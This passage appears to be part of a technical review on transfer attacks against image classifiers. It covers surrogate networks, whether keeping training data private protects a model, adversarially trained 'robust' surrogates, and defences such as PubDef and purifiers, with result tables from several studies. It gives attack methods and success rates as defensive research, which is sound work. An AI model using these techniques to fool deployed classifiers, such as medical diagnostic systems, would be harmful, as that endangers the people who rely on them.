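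Attacks from every surrogate should use the same test images, drawn from all 20 of the victim's classes, with random noise as a baseline. The limit on perturbation size should be low enough that the victim still classifies some images correctly, and each attack should run until its success on a separate validation network stops rising. Untargeted and targeted success should be reported separately. For targeted attacks, an example image can specify the desired class, so every surrogate can use the same feature-level loss, even if it lacks that class. A second attack on class scores would show whether how much shared labels help depends on the loss.

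Classes that mix birds, lorries and chairs are unnatural, and a surrogate may learn worse features from them. Training a surrogate on all 200 narrow classes would help test this, because its classes would be natural but differ from the victim's broad ones.

Even the surrogates with no shared images or labels would have seen the same 200 kinds of object. Two further sets of surrogates would train on less similar data with the same number of images and classes. One would use new photographs of the 200 classes, collected from the web, to measure the effect of changing the source. The other would use 200 unrelated ImageNet classes to measure the effect of changing the objects.

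## Whether private training data protects a classifier

The argument for keeping training data private is that an attacker without the data cannot build a surrogate similar enough to the victim for perturbations to transfer. A hospital, for example, might hope that keeping its scans private protects its diagnostic classifier. Gonçalves and colleagues warn that owners who reason this way may settle for weak defences, because strong ones usually lower accuracy on ordinary images. They give no evidence of how common this is.

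In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) advise developers of medical classifiers not to rely only on public datasets and pretrained networks, and to keep design details private. They also advise using adversarial defences.

### What secrecy can and cannot do

Keeping the training data private limits what an attacker can build, but it protects the classifier only if it makes adversarial perturbations harder to find. A bird classifier has the same weights whether or not its owner publishes the training photographs, so the same perturbations fool it either way.

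Keeping training data private can make effective adversarial perturbations considerably harder to find. Bortsova and colleagues tested classifiers of diabetic eye disease, chest X-rays and breast cancer in lymph-node tissue. Attacks were much less successful when the surrogate and the victim were trained on different data, and success fell further when their architectures also differed. The surrogates performed the same task as the victims, so these tests measure the protection gained by keeping the images private, not the class list.

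The benefit also depends on how easily the attacker can find similar images. Jalwana and colleagues trained surrogates on scraped photographs, and these achieved 81% to 93% of the effect of surrogates trained on ImageNet itself. A private collection of ordinary animal photographs is probably just as easy to imitate, but scans from an unusual instrument may be much harder.

Keeping training data private can also deny attackers examples of the victim's classes, which matters most for targeted attacks. But CD-MTA needs only one image of the desired class. An attacker can find a photo of an indigo bunting without the bird classifier's training data, though a manufacturer might be able to hide images of a fault in an unreleased component.

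A classifier trained on private data still learns features that other networks also learn, such as edges and textures. This may be why even the chest X-ray surrogate in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* was somewhat useful for attacking ImageNet classifiers.

### CD-MTA against adversarially trained victims

For each training image, adversarial training searches for the perturbation within a set limit that most raises the network's loss, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. L∞ training limits the change to each pixel value, as ε does, while L2 training limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation.

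Gonçalves and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 classifiers trained in both ways, with 800 ImageNet classes as targets and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table compares the targeted success of these attacks with the results for an ordinary ResNet-50.

| Surrogate | Ordinary victim | L2-trained victim | L∞-trained victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 30.03% | 3.12% | 0.15% |
| ResNet-50 | 63.31% (the surrogate itself) | 8.27% | 0.30% |
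| DenseNet-121 | 44.11% | 13.72% | 0.56% |

If the example image had no influence on the victim's answer, the success rate could still reach about 0.13%. L∞ training therefore removed nearly all of the attack's ability to choose the class. L2 training was less effective, but Gonçalves and colleagues do not state the perturbation limits used in training, so the table does not show that L∞ training is better in general. The attack's budget of 16/255 also allows an L2 norm of about 24 on a 224×224-pixel image, which may be far larger than the perturbations used in L2 training.

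CD-MTA was also tested against a network trained on Stylized ImageNet, which replaces the textures of ImageNet's photographs with those of paintings and so teaches a network to rely more on shape. The attack's success rate ranged from 6.59% to 21.91%, rising to between 14.80% and 35.51% when the training set also included the ordinary photographs. This fits the view that CD-MTA works partly through texture, although a network trained only on stylised images may also be worse at recognising the class in the example image.

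These victims and the surrogates were all trained on ImageNet, so the results do not measure how well adversarial training protects a classifier trained on private data. The results also count only targeted successes, so a victim that rarely outputs the attacker's chosen class may still misclassify many of the perturbed images.

### Robust networks as surrogates

The surrogates in those tests were trained in the ordinary way, but an attacker can also download adversarially trained networks, which researchers call robust. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested whether robust networks make better surrogates. They adversarially trained 36 architectures on ImageNet with perturbations limited to 2/255 and took ordinary versions of the same architectures from a public library.

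The transfer test used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as victims, each in an ordinary and a robust version. The attack was run on 2,000 test images with a perturbation budget of 16/255. It followed gradients averaged over 20 copies of each image at different brightness levels. The table gives the victims' average accuracy under attack, so a lower figure means stronger transfer.

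| Surrogates | Ordinary victims | Robust victims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Robust | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Replacing ordinary surrogates with robust ones lowered the accuracy of ordinary victims by another 6 points and that of robust victims by another 35. Robust surrogates had this advantage whether the surrogate and victim were both convolutional networks, both transformers, or one of each.

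Robust victims were less accurate than ordinary ones even before the attack, which may be why they appear more vulnerable to robust surrogates in the bottom row. Awad and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 labels 60.59% of unaltered images correctly, compared with about 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50. That difference is about as large as the 13-point gap in the bottom row.

The robust networks were only mildly robust. The attack's budget was eight times the perturbation limit used in their training, and an attacker with full access could reduce their accuracy to between 3% and 13% with a budget of only 5/255. Networks trained with larger limits might behave differently, both as surrogates and as victims.

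Awad and colleagues attribute the effect to the features that robust networks learn. In their example, a robust DenseNet-121 relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on feather textures and the background. They suggest that different networks share the larger, more meaningful features, so perturbations that disturb these features transfer more widely. A few example images are not enough to establish this explanation.

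Adversarial training could protect one network while making robust networks more alike. Suppose 100 kinds of small pixel change fool an ordinary network, and ten of them also fool other networks. After adversarial training, only 12 kinds still fool it, but eight of those also fool other robust networks. The network is much harder to attack, but the share of successful attacks that transfer has risen from one in ten to two in three.

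### Sensitivities that robust classifiers share

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared networks' weaknesses more directly in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. For each image, they computed the gradient of a network's loss and marked every pixel value +1 or −1 according to the gradient's sign, or 0 if the gradient was close to zero. They then measured how closely two networks' maps matched by averaging their cosine similarity over 100 images.

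The maps of four robust ImageNet classifiers with different architectures were consistently similar. Maps from two ordinary classifiers, or from an ordinary and a robust one, had near-zero similarity. Robust training had evidently made the four classifiers sensitive to some of the same pixels, in the same direction.

To test whether this similarity leads to transfer, they ran a plain 10-step iterative attack on 500 images that every network had labelled correctly. The table gives the average share of attacked images that fooled a network other than the surrogate.

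| Surrogate and victims | Budget 4/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 against three other ordinary networks | 2.8% | 6.2% |
| Four robust networks against one another | 5.8% | 37.2% |

Wang, Zheng and colleagues treat the smaller budget, 4/255, as the main test. They warn that untargeted attacks at 16/255 can succeed by damaging the image's content, even if the networks share no particular weakness. At 4/255, robust networks resisted about 94% of transferred perturbations, so the paper's subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", is too strong for these classifiers.

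The low rate partly reflects how hard robust networks are to fool. Even with full access to the victim, the same attack succeeded on only 14% to 42% of images at 4/255. Dividing each transfer rate by the victim's full-access rate gives an average of about 18%. The corresponding figure for the ordinary networks would be about 3% if full access fooled them every time, as it did the ordinary ResNet-50. By this measure, robust networks share more of their weaknesses than ordinary ones do.

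Robust training still helps a victim if the attacker has an ordinary surrogate. At 4/255, perturbations computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 on 0.4% of images, while those computed on the robust network fooled the ordinary one on 5.6%. At 16/255, a robust transformer, Swin-B, was a very good surrogate, and its perturbations fooled four ordinary networks on an average of 78.5% of images. One of the four was an ordinary Swin-B, but the average for the other three was still 73%.

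Wang, Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in systems that answer questions about images, where only the image encoder differed between surrogate and victim. At 4/255, perturbations computed with an ordinary encoder fooled systems with robust encoders in less than 1% of cases, compared with 6% to 12% for perturbations computed with another robust encoder.

The classifiers in this study and in Awad and colleagues' all used ImageNet's classes, so the results don't show whether perturbations made with robust surrogates also transfer better to classifiers trained on other data. They should if robust networks rely on widely useful features. Awad and colleagues' results may also explain why adversarially trained victims sometimes did worse than ordinary ones in Richards and colleagues' experiment, where the surrogates were adversarially trained too.

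### The owner's choices

Adversarial training is the best-supported protection for a single classifier, but it takes a lot of compute and lowers accuracy. *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2020) cites a ResNet-50 whose ImageNet accuracy fell from 76% to 64% after training against perturbations limited to only 2/255. An owner who expects only transfer attacks may be able to avoid most of these drawbacks.

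*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) is a defence against an attacker who knows neither the victim's weights nor its training set and instead uses public models trained for the same task. It trains the victim on ordinary images and on images perturbed using a few public models. The perturbations don't have to be recomputed as the victim's weights change.

The researchers chose one public model from each of several groups, such as ordinary and adversarially trained networks, because the training procedure affected the defence more than other differences between models. In a small trial with four public models, a single network trained against all four kept over 90% accuracy under attack from each. Choosing at random among four networks, each trained against one public model, gave accuracy of at most 73%.

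The main test used 24 public models and 11 attacks. The table gives accuracy without an attack and then under the most damaging combination of model and attack.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% / 0.0% | 81.5% / 0.0% | 80.4% / 0.0% |
| Best adversarial training | 85.3% / 68.8% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 63.0% / 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% / 88.6% | 76.2% / 50.8% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

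PubDef loses only two points of ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 17 for adversarial training. But its threat model excludes attackers who train a network, such as a generator like CD-MTA's, and attackers who can search with many queries. The surrogates also performed the same task as the victim. The owner of a classifier with unusual classes may find no public model for that task, and would then have to train against feature-level perturbations from general-purpose networks. Sitawarin and colleagues did not test that kind of training.

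A classifier's owner can also avoid a common public backbone, since shared pretraining can make the surrogate and the victim more alike. Bortsova and colleagues found that ImageNet pretraining could increase transfer dramatically, even between different architectures. The more pretraining improved the classifiers' performance, the more it increased transfer. Owners who would gain the most protection by giving up the backbone may therefore also lose the most accuracy. Jalwana and colleagues suggest using binary classifiers instead, but their own results provide little support for this.

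An owner can also put a purifier, a network that tries to remove perturbations, in front of the classifier. Naseer and colleagues trained their purifier, NRP, on 25,000 unlabelled photographs. During training, an attack pushed each photograph's features in a VGG network away from their original values, and NRP learned to restore them. NRP therefore doesn't depend on the victim's classes and can protect an existing classifier without retraining it. Naseer and colleagues report that NRP reduced the success rate of one strong transfer attack to 31.9%, compared with 82.6% for the best previous defence.

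Purifiers may fail against an attacker who plans for them. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested eight purifiers other than NRP, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. An attack on the classifier alone succeeded on about 16% of images on average, but one computed through a stand-in purifier succeeded on about 79%. In these tests the attacker had the victim's classifier but not its purifier, which is much more access than an attacker would have to a private model.

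None of the studies discussed here tests a defence on a classifier whose training images and classes are both new to the attacker. Existing attacks could be adapted for such a test. For example, *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations* (2022) uses an autoencoder trained on unlabelled pictures, such as paintings, to attack ImageNet classifiers.

Owners can run such a test themselves. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) lists three main influences on transfer: the surrogate's dataset, the surrogate model and the attack algorithm. It also notes that the surrogate and the victim typically have the same labels. Bortsova and colleagues recommend simulating several kinds of difference between the surrogate and the victim. This takes computing time but doesn't reduce the victim's accuracy, because the victim isn't changed.

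The owner has an advantage over outside researchers in being able to train surrogates on the private data as well as on outside data. With the same architectures, attacks and budget for both, the protection that secrecy provides is

best success with private-data surrogates − best success with outside-data surrogates

The outside surrogates should include robust networks and any public backbone the victim started from. If the difference is small, publishing the data would add little to the attacks tested. Even if it is large, the success rate with the outside surrogates shows how often an attacker without the data would succeed.
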